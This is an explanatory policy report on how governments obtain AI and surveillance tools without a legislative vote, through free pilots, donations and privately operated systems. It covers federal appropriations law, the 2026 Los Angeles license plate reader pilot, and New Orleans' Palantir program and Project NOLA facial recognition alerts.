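# How Governments Acquire AI Through Private Partners Without a Legislative Vote

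## What does a legislature normally control when a government acquires technology?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to read license plates, match faces, look for benefit fraud and estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They often buy these systems from companies instead of building them. US Senator Gary Peters told a committee hearing in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), which quotes Peters, adds that experts put the share higher for state and local governments.

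In most democracies, the government needs a legislative vote to spend public money, so an elected legislature can refuse a technology by refusing to fund it, and can ask questions before it decides. That power is a large part of legislative oversight, which is an elected body's control over the executive through votes on money, laws and contracts, and through hearings and reports. But an agency can also obtain AI without buying it, often without a vote. A company may lend a product for a free trial, a charity may donate one to the police, or a government may provide data or land in exchange for a capability.

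People commonly call such arrangements public-private partnerships, a loose term that more often means a long-term contract to build and run a road or a hospital. Lawyers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, wrote in *Partnering Opportunities* that they knew of no universally accepted definition. This report uses the term broadly for any arrangement in which a private party supplies, funds or runs a capability that a government uses.

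### An ordinary purchase, step by step

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants software that flags suspicious claims. It first includes the cost in its budget request, with detailed written justifications. The request goes to Congress through the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's staff. Congress then enacts an appropriation, a legal authorization to spend public money for a stated purpose, which may be for more or less than the agency requested.

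Congress rarely votes on the software itself, because most modern appropriations are lump sums that cover many programs. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) notes that an item-by-item act for the Defense Department would be as bulky as a telephone directory. Committees often state in their reports how they expect an agency to spend a lump sum. Those instructions do not bind the agency unless Congress puts them in the act, but an agency that ignores them risks a smaller or more restricted appropriation the next year.

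Once the agency has funding, it runs a tender, in which it publishes what it needs, companies bid, and a contracting officer picks a winner. Congress does not ordinarily vote on the resulting contract, but city councils often vote on contracts above an approval threshold set by the city's charter or purchasing code. If the threshold is $100,000, the council would debate a $150,000 software license in public, while an official could sign a $60,000 one alone. Many cities have separate rules for gifts. Some require the council to approve donations above a certain value, and others let a department head decide.

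Parliaments on the British model work more like Congress than like a city council. The government presents its spending plans, called "estimates", and the lower house approves each department's money, called "supply", in large blocks. Ministers then sign most contracts without going back to the house. The government normally has a majority in that house, so members seldom block the spending plans, and much of their influence comes from asking questions and from later audits.

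| Step | What the public learns | Who can say no | If the price is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | The program's purpose and expected cost | The budget office | The agency need not ask for money |
| Appropriation | The sum voted, seldom the product | The legislature | No new vote |
| Tender | The specification, the winner and usually the price | The contracting officer; a losing bidder can protest | Often no tender |
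| Contract vote | The terms, in the papers for a public meeting | The council, above its threshold | The contract falls below any threshold |
| Audit | What the agency spent and sometimes what it got | Nobody, but the legislature can cut later funding | Auditors have no payment to trace |

Some US federal purchasing rules apply only when the government spends money. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying, covers purchases made "with appropriated funds". Under some contracts, a company charges the agency nothing and earns its money from someone else. The regulation does not apply to these contracts, according to *No-cost contracting guidance for conference, meeting, event and trade show planning services* from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government. A separate competition statute still binds civilian agencies,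 though not military ones, and companies can still bring most protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The guidance relies on GAO answers from 2007 and 2008, and the details may change because an executive order of April 2025 started a rewrite of the whole regulation (Wright, 2026, *Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its Impact to Army Acquisition*).

A token price can also let an agency acquire technology without asking Congress for new money. The AI tools in the GSA's OneGov program of 2025 and 2026 were nearly free, so an agency could pay for them from an existing lump-sum appropriation.

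### The federal rules on free money and free help

Congress legislated long ago to keep agencies from living on outside resources. The Constitution's Appropriations Clause bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, points out that the clause governs only money in the Treasury, so an agency could escape it by keeping its income elsewhere. In 1845, customs agents deposited only 85 percent of the import duties they collected and used the rest for expenses and other payments. Congress responded in 1849 with the forerunner of today's Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which requires officials to deposit in the Treasury any money they receive for the government, so that spending it requires an appropriation.

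GAO derives a rule against augmentation, which means adding outside resources to an agency's appropriation without legal authority, from this act and several other statutes. The reasoning is that an appropriation both supplies money and limits how large the activity may be. An agency that supplements its budget from a private source therefore runs a bigger program than Congress agreed to.

A federal appeals court relied on this principle in 1984, in *Motor Coach Industries v. Dole*. The Federal Aviation Administration had waived certain fees for airlines in exchange for payments into a trust. The agency controlled the trust and planned to spend the money on more buses to Dulles airport, near Washington. The court called this an "end-run around normal appropriation channels" that had in effect added $3 million to the agency's budget.

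A different statute, the Antideficiency Act, covers free labor. The act mainly forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, but it also forbids agencies to accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Officials who willfully break it can go to prison for up to two years.

The history of the second prohibition suggests a narrower aim than the ban on free AI it appears to impose on a quick reading. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 1884, temporary workers whom an Interior Department office could not afford to pay took their claim to Congress. Congress paid them and then prohibited the practice to stop agencies from creating moral debts that legislators would later feel bound to settle.

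Someone who promises in advance never to send a bill poses no such danger, so an agency may accept the help, which the law calls a gratuitous service. GAO applied this test in *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014). The Treasury had used four unpaid people for about four to fourteen months each, three of whom wrote daily briefings on European financial markets. Treasury officials argued that the four had waived payment orally. GAO still found a violation, because the person must sign a waiver before the work begins, stating that no payment is expected and giving up any future claim. GAO concluded in *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007) that a formal no-cost contract also satisfies the statute. A company that wants to give an agency a free service can therefore comply with the ban largely by completing the right paperwork, though ethics and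 conflict-of-interest rules still apply.

The law on gifts of goods is less settled. Armstrong (2002), in *Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government*, wrote on GAO's behalf that no agency may accept gifts of goods or services for its own use unless a statute allows it. That was an informal letter to a member of the public, and GAO's manual is less strict. According to the manual, most GAO decisions apply the augmentation rule only to money. GAO acknowledges there that the distinction is hard to defend logically, since you get a clean car and keep your money whether a friend washes the car or pays for the wash.

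The most relevant decision is from 1991, when GAO allowed private carriers to install computer equipment at the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated their rates, to make electronically filed rates easier to consult. But GAO suggested that the commission would be improperly augmenting its appropriation if staff used the equipment for word processing. A general-purpose AI system is more likely to raise that problem because staff can use it for almost anything. It is also unclear which line of decisions would apply. A subscription to a model on a company's own servers looks like a service, while a donated camera or server is property, and according to the GSA's guidance, GAO had never ruled on a no-cost contract for property.

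Congress can require a particular agency to get legislative approval for donated technology as well as for purchases. The U.S. Code's *Use of appropriated funds* section for the Department of Homeland Security bars the department from accepting donated services or property unless an appropriations act permits it in advance, with two exceptions.

### Two arguments that buying is making policy

All these rules protect the legislature's control of money. Two law review articles from Berkeley argue that acquiring a technology can also settle policy questions that elected officials ought to decide.

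Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, studied how American police departments got their surveillance equipment. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress made tens of billions of dollars available for local police equipment and training. The grant programs in Crump's cases did not require a city's elected officials to help choose the equipment, and the federal government gave no systematic guidance on how to use it. A police department could therefore acquire a powerful tool with federal money while its city council barely knew about it.

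In 2008, Seattle's council voted to let the police chief accept about $3.6 million in federal money to train emergency workers for terrorist attacks. The police department spent about $82,500 of it on a small surveillance drone, which the council's ordinance did not mention. Council members learned of the purchase from the press in 2012, after an advocacy group sued federal regulators for records of drone flights. Council member Nick Licata remembered asking where the drones had come from and being told, "oh, you approved it two years ago." The council responded in 2013 with the first ordinance of its kind, requiring city agencies to get its approval before deploying surveillance technology. In Oakland, staff had kept the council informed about a center that would link the city's cameras and sensors, but the council's review took two minutes and members needed years to understand the plan.

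Crump picked Seattle, Oakland and San Diego because records about them were plentiful, and warns against drawing causal conclusions from them. The article's case that the practice is widespread rests mostly on the size of the grants. In one program year, for example, 113 state and local governments used a single Justice Department program to buy license plate readers, cameras that record plates and when and where they were seen. That figure does not show how many councils had debated the purchase first. The three cases are better evidence that a vote gives members little control when they do not know what they are voting on.

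In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) begin with the choices involved in designing machine-learning systems. These systems find patterns in data instead of following explicit instructions, but someone must decide what a system should optimize, what exactly it should predict, which kind of model and data to use, and how staff should work with its output. Each decision can favor some people over others. For example, a fraud detector that misses fewer fraudulent claims will usually accuse more honest claimants, and deciding how many wrong accusations to tolerate is a political question.

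If a US agency made that choice by writing a regulation, it would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from those steps, and under a contract the vendor ends up making the choice. Purchasing law has its own safeguards, but they are meant to secure good prices and fair competition, and usually only losing bidders can go to court.

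Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a program Wisconsin bought to estimate offenders' risk of committing new crimes. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use in sentencing. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the federal government's lawyer conceded that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question. He still advised the justices not to hear the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin officials had deliberated about COMPAS's use of gender. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail on how it was developed.

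Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the design of such systems as policymaking, with expert advice, public input and recorded reasons. Their remedy works mainly inside the agency. Wisconsin paid for COMPAS, but whatever budget checks applied did not reveal how the system treated gender, so a spending vote is a poor tool for examining how an AI system works. It is still one of the few times when someone outside the agency can demand answers and refuse the money if none come. When an agency gets a system for free, outsiders lose that opportunity, and under Mulligan and Bamberger's account nothing else in the acquisition process is likely to replace it.

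### Evasion, gap and delegation

Acquiring AI without a legislative vote is sometimes illegal but often lawful. In a city whose council must approve any technology contract above $100,000, a police chief who wants a $180,000 face-matching system would need the council's approval to buy it.

Evasion means breaking a rule that requires a vote. For example, the chief signs two $90,000 contracts with the same company in the same week, although the purchasing code forbids splitting a purchase to stay under the threshold for a vote.

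A gap is a case that no rule covers. For example, suppose a company offers an agency a system free for a year, and the procurement code covers only contracts that have a price. The agency's chief can accept the offer without breaking any rule.

Delegation means using a power that the legislature gave the executive in advance. Some years earlier, the council had authorized the city manager to sign any contract that a federal grant would pay for. When a grant arrived, the manager signed the contract and the council heard about it afterwards.

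Some real cases fit these categories more clearly than others. The appeals court saw the airport bus fund as an evasion. Seattle's park cameras are a clear example of a gap. The council had barred the use of certain funds for surveillance cameras but had not prohibited the cameras themselves, so in 2008 the police found other money and switched on three in a city park without telling the council. Council members later agreed to a 21-month trial in three more parks, then ordered the cameras removed when the city auditor found no evidence that they had reduced crime. The Seattle drone is closer to delegation, because the council had authorized the police chief to accept the grant, though it understood the purpose to be training.

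The remedy depends on the category. Evasion calls for enforcement, a gap calls for a new rule, and a legislature that regrets a delegation has to narrow or withdraw it. When lawyers disagree about the rule, they may also disagree about the category. For example, a federal agency that accepts donated servers without a gift statute has evaded the law on Armstrong's reading, but it may only have found a gap on the looser reading in GAO's manual.

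## How can a free pilot go ahead without a vote?

A pilot is a temporary, often free, use of a product that officials present as a test before any purchase. Because a free pilot normally falls below any approval threshold, an official or an appointed board can agree to it alone. In Los Angeles in October 2026, nine of the fifteen city council members voted to stop a free police pilot, but it went ahead.

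The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) wanted to try 30 automated license plate readers (ALPRs) for three months. Axon Enterprise, which already supplied the department's Tasers and body cameras, would charge nothing for them. A subcontractor, Ubicquia, would clamp the cameras to the tops of streetlights and run them on the lights' electricity, according to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). Ubicquia advertises AI that can identify vehicles, plates, pedestrians and other objects. LAPD officials told the council that their plate readers do not recognize faces, record sound or identify drivers and passengers.

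### Why nine votes out of fifteen were not enough

The Board of Police Commissioners, the appointed body that oversees the LAPD, approved the pilot on September 22. City officials said the agreement did not need council approval, as the local news site MyNewsLA reported in *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026).

The council could still step in under section 245 of the city charter, which council member Katy Yaroslavsky (2026) quoted in a motion to change the section's deadlines. A board's decision becomes final after the council's next five regular meeting days unless two-thirds of the council (ten members) vote to take it up. Vetoing the decision then also takes ten votes. The council can veto most board decisions but cannot amend them, according to LA Watchdog's opinion column *The LA Charter That Keeps on Giving*.

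Council member Hugo Soto-Martinez and council president Marqueece Harris-Dawson proposed that the council take up the pilot. They wrote that the aim was "not necessarily to veto the action" but mainly to let the public and the council learn more about the technology and the new safeguards. On October 6 the council agreed by 10 to 4, the minimum needed. Its Public Safety Committee then advised a veto by 3 to 2. On October 27 the full council voted 9 to 6 for the veto, one vote short (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Harris-Dawson, who had backed the review, was one of the six who opposed the veto.

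An ordinary purchase needs a majority of this council, which is eight votes. The pilot's six supporters would have lost a vote on a purchase, but they won this one because their opponents needed ten votes to block the pilot. If nobody on the council had raised the matter, the pilot would have become final without any elected official voting on it.

This is a delegation in the previous section's terms. The charter lets the board decide and leaves the council a veto that is hard to use. Critics nevertheless complained that the council used it too freely, on matters as small as a privacy wall and a pedestrian bridge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *City Council's political trump card raises abuse of power accusations* (2014).

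Which side carried the burden mattered more in 2026 because support for plate readers had shrunk. The council acquired about $400,000 worth of them for the LAPD between June and October 2025, and only two members consistently voted no, CalMatters (2025) reported. In January 2026 the council voted 10 to 4 to accept more as a donation from a police charity, according to the Los Angeles City Clerk's *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council* (2026). By October, nine members were willing to block 30 cameras, although some may have wanted stricter safeguards rather than no cameras.

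The donated cameras also cost the city nothing, yet the council voted on them. The form of the deal seems to matter as well as the price, since the January item was a gift of equipment and the pilot was a short agreement with a supplier.

### The arguments on each side

Soto-Martinez wanted three conditions met before the cameras went up, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026). An independent auditor would examine how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate data, the police commissioners would oversee any sharing of data outside the department, and fewer LAPD employees would have access to the data. The council could not add these conditions to the agreement, so Soto-Martinez had to ask for a veto that would send the pilot back to the commissioners.

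The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General had already found problems in all three areas. In *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (July 2026), it reported that LAPD policy required periodic audits of how staff used plate data, but that the department's audit division had issued only one, in 2022. The LAPD shared data with 15 other California agencies and did not regularly inspect their searches.

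The LAPD's patrol cars carry Axon plate readers, but officers search the data through an application run by another supplier, Flock Safety. The department had no written agreement covering the security of that arrangement, and the inspector general could not determine how much of the data Flock could see.

These details became a political issue mainly because of Flock. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Washington reported that a Flock pilot program had let federal agencies see local police forces' license plate data without those forces' knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that police in Dayton, Ohio, found that outside agencies had run more than 7,000 immigration-related searches of the city's Flock data, and that officials covered all 72 cameras with trash bags.

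California law bars police from sharing license plate data with federal agencies. In July 2025, LAPD staff checked the department's searches and found none containing the words "immigration" or "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. This is only weak reassurance, because officers can word part of their reason for a search however they like. Council member Eunisses Hernandez argued that more cameras could endanger the immigrant families the council had said it wanted to protect.

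Supporters replied that the LAPD had already fixed its rules. The revised policy kept ownership of the data with the city, banned unauthorized secondary uses, limited access to certain officers and shortened the period in which they could search. Officers would also need to pass a test and get a supervisor's approval, according to *LA Streetlight Camera Pilot Faces Scrutiny Over Invasion of Privacy* (2026). Department policy required officers to confirm an alert through an independent source before making a stop. Council member Traci Park added that the LAPD needed the technology because it was struggling to recruit and keep officers.

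Bob Blumenfield, whose west San Fernando Valley district would get the cameras, offered to support a separate review of the policy but did not want to delay the pilot. He said people had already put time and money into it, according to *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). Such investments can become a reason to continue even a free pilot before anyone has switched on a camera.

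The supporters' best argument was that the Axon agreement was stricter than some earlier deals and, according to LAPD officials, would be the template for all future plate reader suppliers. A 2023 memorandum with Flock, for example, had let that company use the recordings for any purpose. But the department could improve its rules without 30 new cameras. It already had access to more than 1,900 plate-reading cameras, and its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, told the committee that many of the safeguards were already coming into effect. The police chief had sent all staff a notice about them on October 16, four days before the committee met. A veto would have delayed the pilot and perhaps the new template, but probably not most of the safeguards.

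As part of the council's intervention, John Lee, who chaired the committee and supported the pilot, also asked the police commissioners to audit its results and confirm that safeguards were in place before they expanded it or made it permanent. The audit would cover privacy, security, data retention and compliance, and would identify everyone with direct or indirect access to the data. It would answer some of the opponents' questions, but only after the cameras had been running, and the findings would go to the appointed commissioners.

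### The $235 million contract with the same company

On the day they approved the free pilot, the commissioners also voted 3 to 0 for a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon. It would provide more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras with plate readers, along with body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and Draft One, an AI tool that writes the first draft of a police report from body-camera audio. That contract had to go to the council, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026).

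The larger deal, with more than fifty times as many plate readers, therefore needed a majority in favor, while the smaller one needed only to avoid a two-thirds vote against it. A rule based on price makes some sense, because the larger contract commits far more public money. But it fits less well with the council members' concerns about the pilot, which were about who could search the data and had little to do with cost.

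The timing also makes it harder to see the pilot as a neutral trial of a new supplier. Axon had held a ten-year contract with the LAPD since 2016. The department added plate reading to its Axon agreement in 2022 and activated it in about 1,500 patrol cars the following year. By the time the streetlight pilot came up, the commissioners had endorsed another ten years with Axon. If the streetlight cameras work with the rest of Axon's system, keeping them will be easier than switching to a competitor's.

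### A six-month loan that lasted longer

The LAPD had accepted free plate readers before. After the Palisades fire of January 2025, Flock lent it 50 cameras for the burned area under a six-month agreement. The inspector general found them still in use in July 2026, almost a year after the original term ended. Flock's lawyer and the police chief had signed the department's copy of the agreement, but the space for the city attorney's approval was blank.

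The LAPD's *2025 MOU* (2026), a memorandum of understanding with Flock, allowed either side to end the loan with 14 days' notice. Flock would then remove its equipment, and the LAPD could download its data before the company deleted the rest. The city owned the data, but Flock could analyze it in anonymized form to improve its own products. The agreement had no provision for data breaches, so the city took on a risk even though it paid nothing.

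The loan was one of several ways the LAPD gained plate readers with little or no money from its own budget. By July 2026 it could use 298 pole-mounted cameras. Two council districts had paid for 139 of them, a federal grant for 60 and a police charity for 49. Flock had lent the other 50.

Pressure for tighter control had been building for months. In March 2026, police commissioner Jeff Skobin asked the LAPD for a report on its relationship with Flock (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body*, 2026). In May, a motion filed with the Los Angeles City Council (2026) proposed that the council "request" that the commissioners avoid new agreements or pilots with Flock.

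In July the inspector general went further and recommended that the LAPD stop adding cameras and signing contracts until the public had a chance to comment and the department had reassessed its suppliers. If the LAPD kept using plate readers, the inspector general said, the commissioners should approve every supplier agreement, even if no money changed hands. That month the commissioners decided that any new plate reader contract would need public input and their vote, according to Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026).

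The Axon pilot received more scrutiny than the Palisades loan appears to have had. The commissioners considered it in public, which gave the council a decision it could review. But the body that had to approve it was still appointed.

### What would make a pilot a real test?

A free trial can be a sensible way to avoid buying a bad product. To do that, it needs a question it could answer either way, a measure of success chosen in advance, an end date, and a published result that decision-makers see before they commit to anything further.

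Gialamas called the Los Angeles pilot "a test of technology" to see whether it suited the needs of the department and of the communities asking for it. That aim is too broad to define what would count as failure. The LAPD already had 298 pole-mounted cameras, so it did not need 30 more to learn whether plate readers on poles are useful. A better pilot would test whether cameras on streetlights lead officers to stolen cars that the readers in patrol cars miss.

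The inspector general's review illustrates why the LAPD should choose its measure before the pilot starts. The office tried to find out what came of about 50,000 alerts, covering 5,911 different plates, from Axon's patrol-car readers in August and September 2025. For 4,575 of those plates, the system listed "no action taken", but it also entered that phrase automatically whenever an officer selected nothing. When several cars went to the same stop, their officers often logged conflicting outcomes. The department's roof-mounted readers, which come from Motorola, did not record outcomes.

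The alerts led officers to 337 stolen vehicles and 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, the plate matched the list but the car was not stolen, which often means the record was outdated. That is roughly one mistaken alert for every two recoveries, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody knows what happened after most of the alerts. The figures also don't show how many of the 337 cars the police would have found without the alerts.

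A useful pilot would compare the area around the streetlights with a similar area that had no new cameras, and count only the additional recoveries. Patrol-car alerts alone led to 144 recoveries in the LAPD's Valley Bureau during those two months, so the department could credit the new cameras with cars it would have found without them. The pilot should also count mistaken stops. Officers used high-risk tactics, which generally involve drawn guns, in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, and an innocent driver could face the same treatment. Lee's audit of how the LAPD handles the data matters, but it would not show whether the cameras lead to more recoveries.

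The Axon pilot handles its end date better than the Palisades loan did, at least on paper. Both had a fixed term, but the 50 Flock cameras in the Palisades loan stayed up after theirs ended. An end date works only if the cameras shut off by default and keeping them on requires a decision by someone with authority. Who makes that decision also matters in a city with a veto like Los Angeles's. If the commissioners extend a free pilot, opponents on the council may again need ten votes to block the extension, whereas a paid contract that requires council approval would need a majority in favor.

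Gialamas promised that the LAPD would "test, evaluate and report back" before any longer-term decision. The three-month Axon pilot will not end before late January 2027, so there are no final results to judge yet. The inspector general's review included no comparable evaluation of the Palisades loan, since its outcome figures come only from patrol cars. By these criteria, the loan does not count as a test, because it only provided free equipment, and it ran past its planned end date. The Axon pilot could still become a test if the LAPD sets a narrower question and a baseline before it counts any results.

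The department's recent drone pilot was closer to the usual trial followed by a decision. It ran for six months and included about 3,000 flights. In February 2026 the police commissioners approved a $2.1 million donation for 24 drones and docking stations, and the plan then went to the mayor and the council, according to *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026). A flight count measures how much officers used the drones rather than how much good they did, but elected officials had at least some results before the larger program began.

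## How do donors and private operators supply AI to the police?

Unlike a free pilot, which has an end date, a donated system can run for years. If a private group keeps the equipment and shares only the results, there may be no agreement to approve. Police in New Orleans have used both donated and privately operated AI. From 2012 to 2018, the company Palantir gave the city software that picked out residents likely to shoot someone or be shot. Later, a nonprofit called Project NOLA scanned faces in the street and told officers where to find wanted people. The city did not pay for either system, and its council did not approve either one.

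### Palantir's gift, 2012 to 2018

Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company that started with money from the CIA's venture capital firm, came to New Orleans through James Carville, a Democratic strategist and paid adviser to the company. Carville and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met Mayor Mitch Landrieu, whose city had one of the highest murder rates in the country. On February 23, 2012, Landrieu signed an agreement that gave the city free use of Palantir's software. Most residents could not learn of it until six years later, when The Verge, in partnership with Type Investigations, published an investigation by Ali Winston.

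Palantir offered the software as charity through the mayor's anti-violence program, NOLA For Life, so the deal never went through public procurement. New Orleans also has a "strong mayor" government, in which the council does not approve police contracts or policies, so the council might not have voted on a paid contract either. But Palantir's police software and support can cost millions of dollars a year, and council members would probably have asked about a budget item that large.

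Council president Jason Williams told Winston that nobody on the council would have known about the program, because it was not part of "our budget allocations or our oversight". Susan Guidry, who chaired the criminal justice committee, had never heard of it. Neither had two University of Cincinnati professors who helped design the police gang database that fed the software. Carville did praise the program on a California radio station in 2014, and Palantir mentioned it in a 2015 philanthropy report, but Winston found no public presentation in which the company discussed forecasts for individuals in detail.

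The city gave Palantir free access to criminal and non-criminal records to train the company's forecasting software. From January 2013 the city also let Palantir use its law enforcement account with Accurint, a LexisNexis service that searches court filings, addresses, phone numbers and social media data.

The software combined databases that the police had kept apart. *NOLA Murder Reduction*, Palantir's own account of the project, lists emergency calls, police reports, ballistics, jail bookings, parole records and the gang database among the main sources. Winston adds jailhouse phone calls and social media posts. Another source was the field interview cards that officers filled out after encounters with residents, even when they made no arrest. Officers completed more than 70,000 cards in 2011 and 2012, after the police chief made the cards a measure of performance.

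An analyst would start with a shooting victim and use the software to trace that person's links to others through shared police stops, reports, addresses or posts. This technique, social network analysis, draws on research suggesting that shootings cluster among people connected to earlier shootings. Analysts listed about 3,900 residents, roughly 1 percent of the population, whom they considered most likely to be involved in gun violence. Officials then chose people on the list who were in custody or under court supervision to attend "call-ins", meetings where police threatened prosecution for further violence and social services offered help. Police also used the software to map gangs for racketeering cases.

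### How well did the forecasts work?

Palantir wrote that analysts could identify 35 to 50 percent of likely shooting victims from the 3,900 people. Its table for 2014 shows that 38 of the 146 people who died in shootings that year, or 26 percent, came from a high-risk group of 2,916. The two percentages are not fully comparable because the higher one seems to include victims who survived.

People on the list died in shootings at about 45 times the rate of other residents, but almost 99 percent of them did not die that way in 2014. Palantir does not state whether analysts finalized the list before the year began. If they kept adding people as new shootings happened, the table overstates how accurate the forecast was.

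Murders fell by 21.9 percent in 2013 and 2014 compared with the two previous years, and Carville credited the project with much of the decline. Nicholas Corsaro, one of the Cincinnati professors, evaluated the call-in strategy without knowing about Palantir's part in it. He found that homicides fell across the city when the strategy began, but not by a statistically significant amount in the Central City neighborhoods it targeted. The software is therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop.

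The program's social services achieved little. Of the 308 people who attended call-ins through March 2017, 32 had held a job through a referral, seven had completed vocational training, and 50 had been detained again. Prosecutors did more, indicting 83 alleged gang members in 16 months.

Defense lawyers did not know about the software either. In one gang case, prosecutors gave the defense more than 60,000 pages of evidence, none of which mentioned Palantir, according to a source familiar with the trial. After Winston's story appeared, Kentrell Hickerson challenged his racketeering conviction, arguing that prosecutors had withheld material about the software. The district attorney's office replied that the software had played no role in his case.

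Mayor Landrieu's office announced two weeks after the story that it would not renew the agreement, which the city had already extended three times, Type Investigations reported. The program had also started on a mayor's decision alone.

### The rules of 2020 and 2022

In December 2020 the council voted 6 to 1 to ban predictive policing, facial recognition and two other surveillance tools. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), Williams and a local advocacy group had drafted a much broader ordinance that required an approval process and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The final version dropped both requirements and banned only four tools the council already knew about, so the police did not have to bring new ones to the council.

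The facial recognition ban lasted less than two years. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) recounts that the council reversed it in July 2022, after a rise in homicides, and passed "guardrails" two weeks later. The sponsors had wanted a judge to approve each search, but they removed that step when the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. Police would instead report their searches to a council committee every quarter.

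The ordinance was written for cases in which a detective has a photograph of one unknown suspect, and it did not allow the police to use facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool".

### Live alerts without a contract

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009 to link privately hosted security cameras into one network. Homes, bars, churches and other hosts now have about 5,000 of its cameras. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (2026) reports that hosts pay for the connection, starting at $20 a month. Staff watch the feeds from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. For years the group mainly supplied detectives with recordings of crimes.

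Then a local woman left the group $87,000. Lagarde spent the money on cameras that can recognize a face from about 700 feet away, and about 200 of the network's cameras eventually had facial recognition. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), the investigation that exposed the system, dates the first facial recognition cameras to early 2023, but Lagarde has told other reporters it was 2022.

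Lagarde or a colleague added a wanted person's details to a list, often from a police press release. The cameras compared passing faces with the list. When the software found a likely match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones, and the officers went to find the person. Officers could not search the system themselves or change the list. Palantir's gift had needed the mayor's signature. Project NOLA, however, had no formal contract with the city, and officers signed up for the alerts individually, Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025).

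The Washington Post's findings differ from the 2022 ordinance at every step:

| | What the ordinance required | What happened with the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A detective sends a still image of one suspect | Cameras check every passing face |
| Checking the match | Two trained examiners at a state center must agree | Officers look into it on the spot |
| Crimes | Violent crimes | At least four people arrested faced only nonviolent charges |
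| Reports to the council | Details of each search | None of the arrests appeared |

Whether the police broke the ordinance depends on who was using the technology. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) points out that the 2022 rules assume the police do the searching. Williams, who in 2018 had never heard of the Palantir program and who championed the 2020 ban, defended the arrangement as district attorney. He told The Washington Post that a call from Lagarde was no different from a call from a neighbor who sees a crime through her window.

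That comparison fits unsolicited tips, but the police often asked for help. In 2024 a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde still images from city cameras. Project NOLA found clearer footage and suggested a name, and the detective got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later an alert led officers to him. The police report credited Lagarde's help without mentioning facial recognition. But a police sergeant said that the detective had asked only for videos and that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role.

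The council had considered this distinction in 2020. Its ban let the city use evidence from facial recognition only if no city official had requested it or known that someone was generating it. Officers who install an app to receive matches don't meet that condition. On these facts, the alerts look more like evasion than a gap in the ban, although the ban might not cover an unsolicited phone call.

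A purchase would also have required someone to examine the equipment. The Washington Post found that several of the cameras looked nearly identical to models from Dahua, a Chinese company whose products Congress has barred federal agencies from buying. Dahua made the viewing app on some officers' phones. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick did not know who had made the cameras or the app.

### The pause and the ordinance that failed

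Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025, after a captain flagged them as a possible problem and about two months after The Washington Post began asking for records. Lagarde's staff kept receiving the alerts and told police by phone, text and email where wanted people were. State police and federal agencies still received alerts directly, which Kirkpatrick called a "double standard", according to Biometric Update.

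Council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas then proposed an ordinance to legalize live facial recognition. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) explains that it covered missing persons and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The police could run their own system or contract with Project NOLA. Both Kirkpatrick and Green preferred a police-run system because the city already had ways to hold the police department accountable.

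In *Project Dystopia*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) argued that a department that had ignored modest limits should not get wider powers. Opponents drew a more practical argument from a new state law. The ordinance barred the use of the data for immigration enforcement, but from August 2025 Louisiana officials who refused a federal immigration agency's request for cooperation could face criminal charges. Council member JP Morrell said he would vote no because the city could not keep its promise under that law.

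Thomas withdrew the ordinance that month. His mayoral campaign cited the state law and a need for more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The withdrawal left the 2022 rules in force and the private network with no rules of its own. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group that opposed the ordinance, told NPR that without a clearer ban "we've defaulted to a private model".

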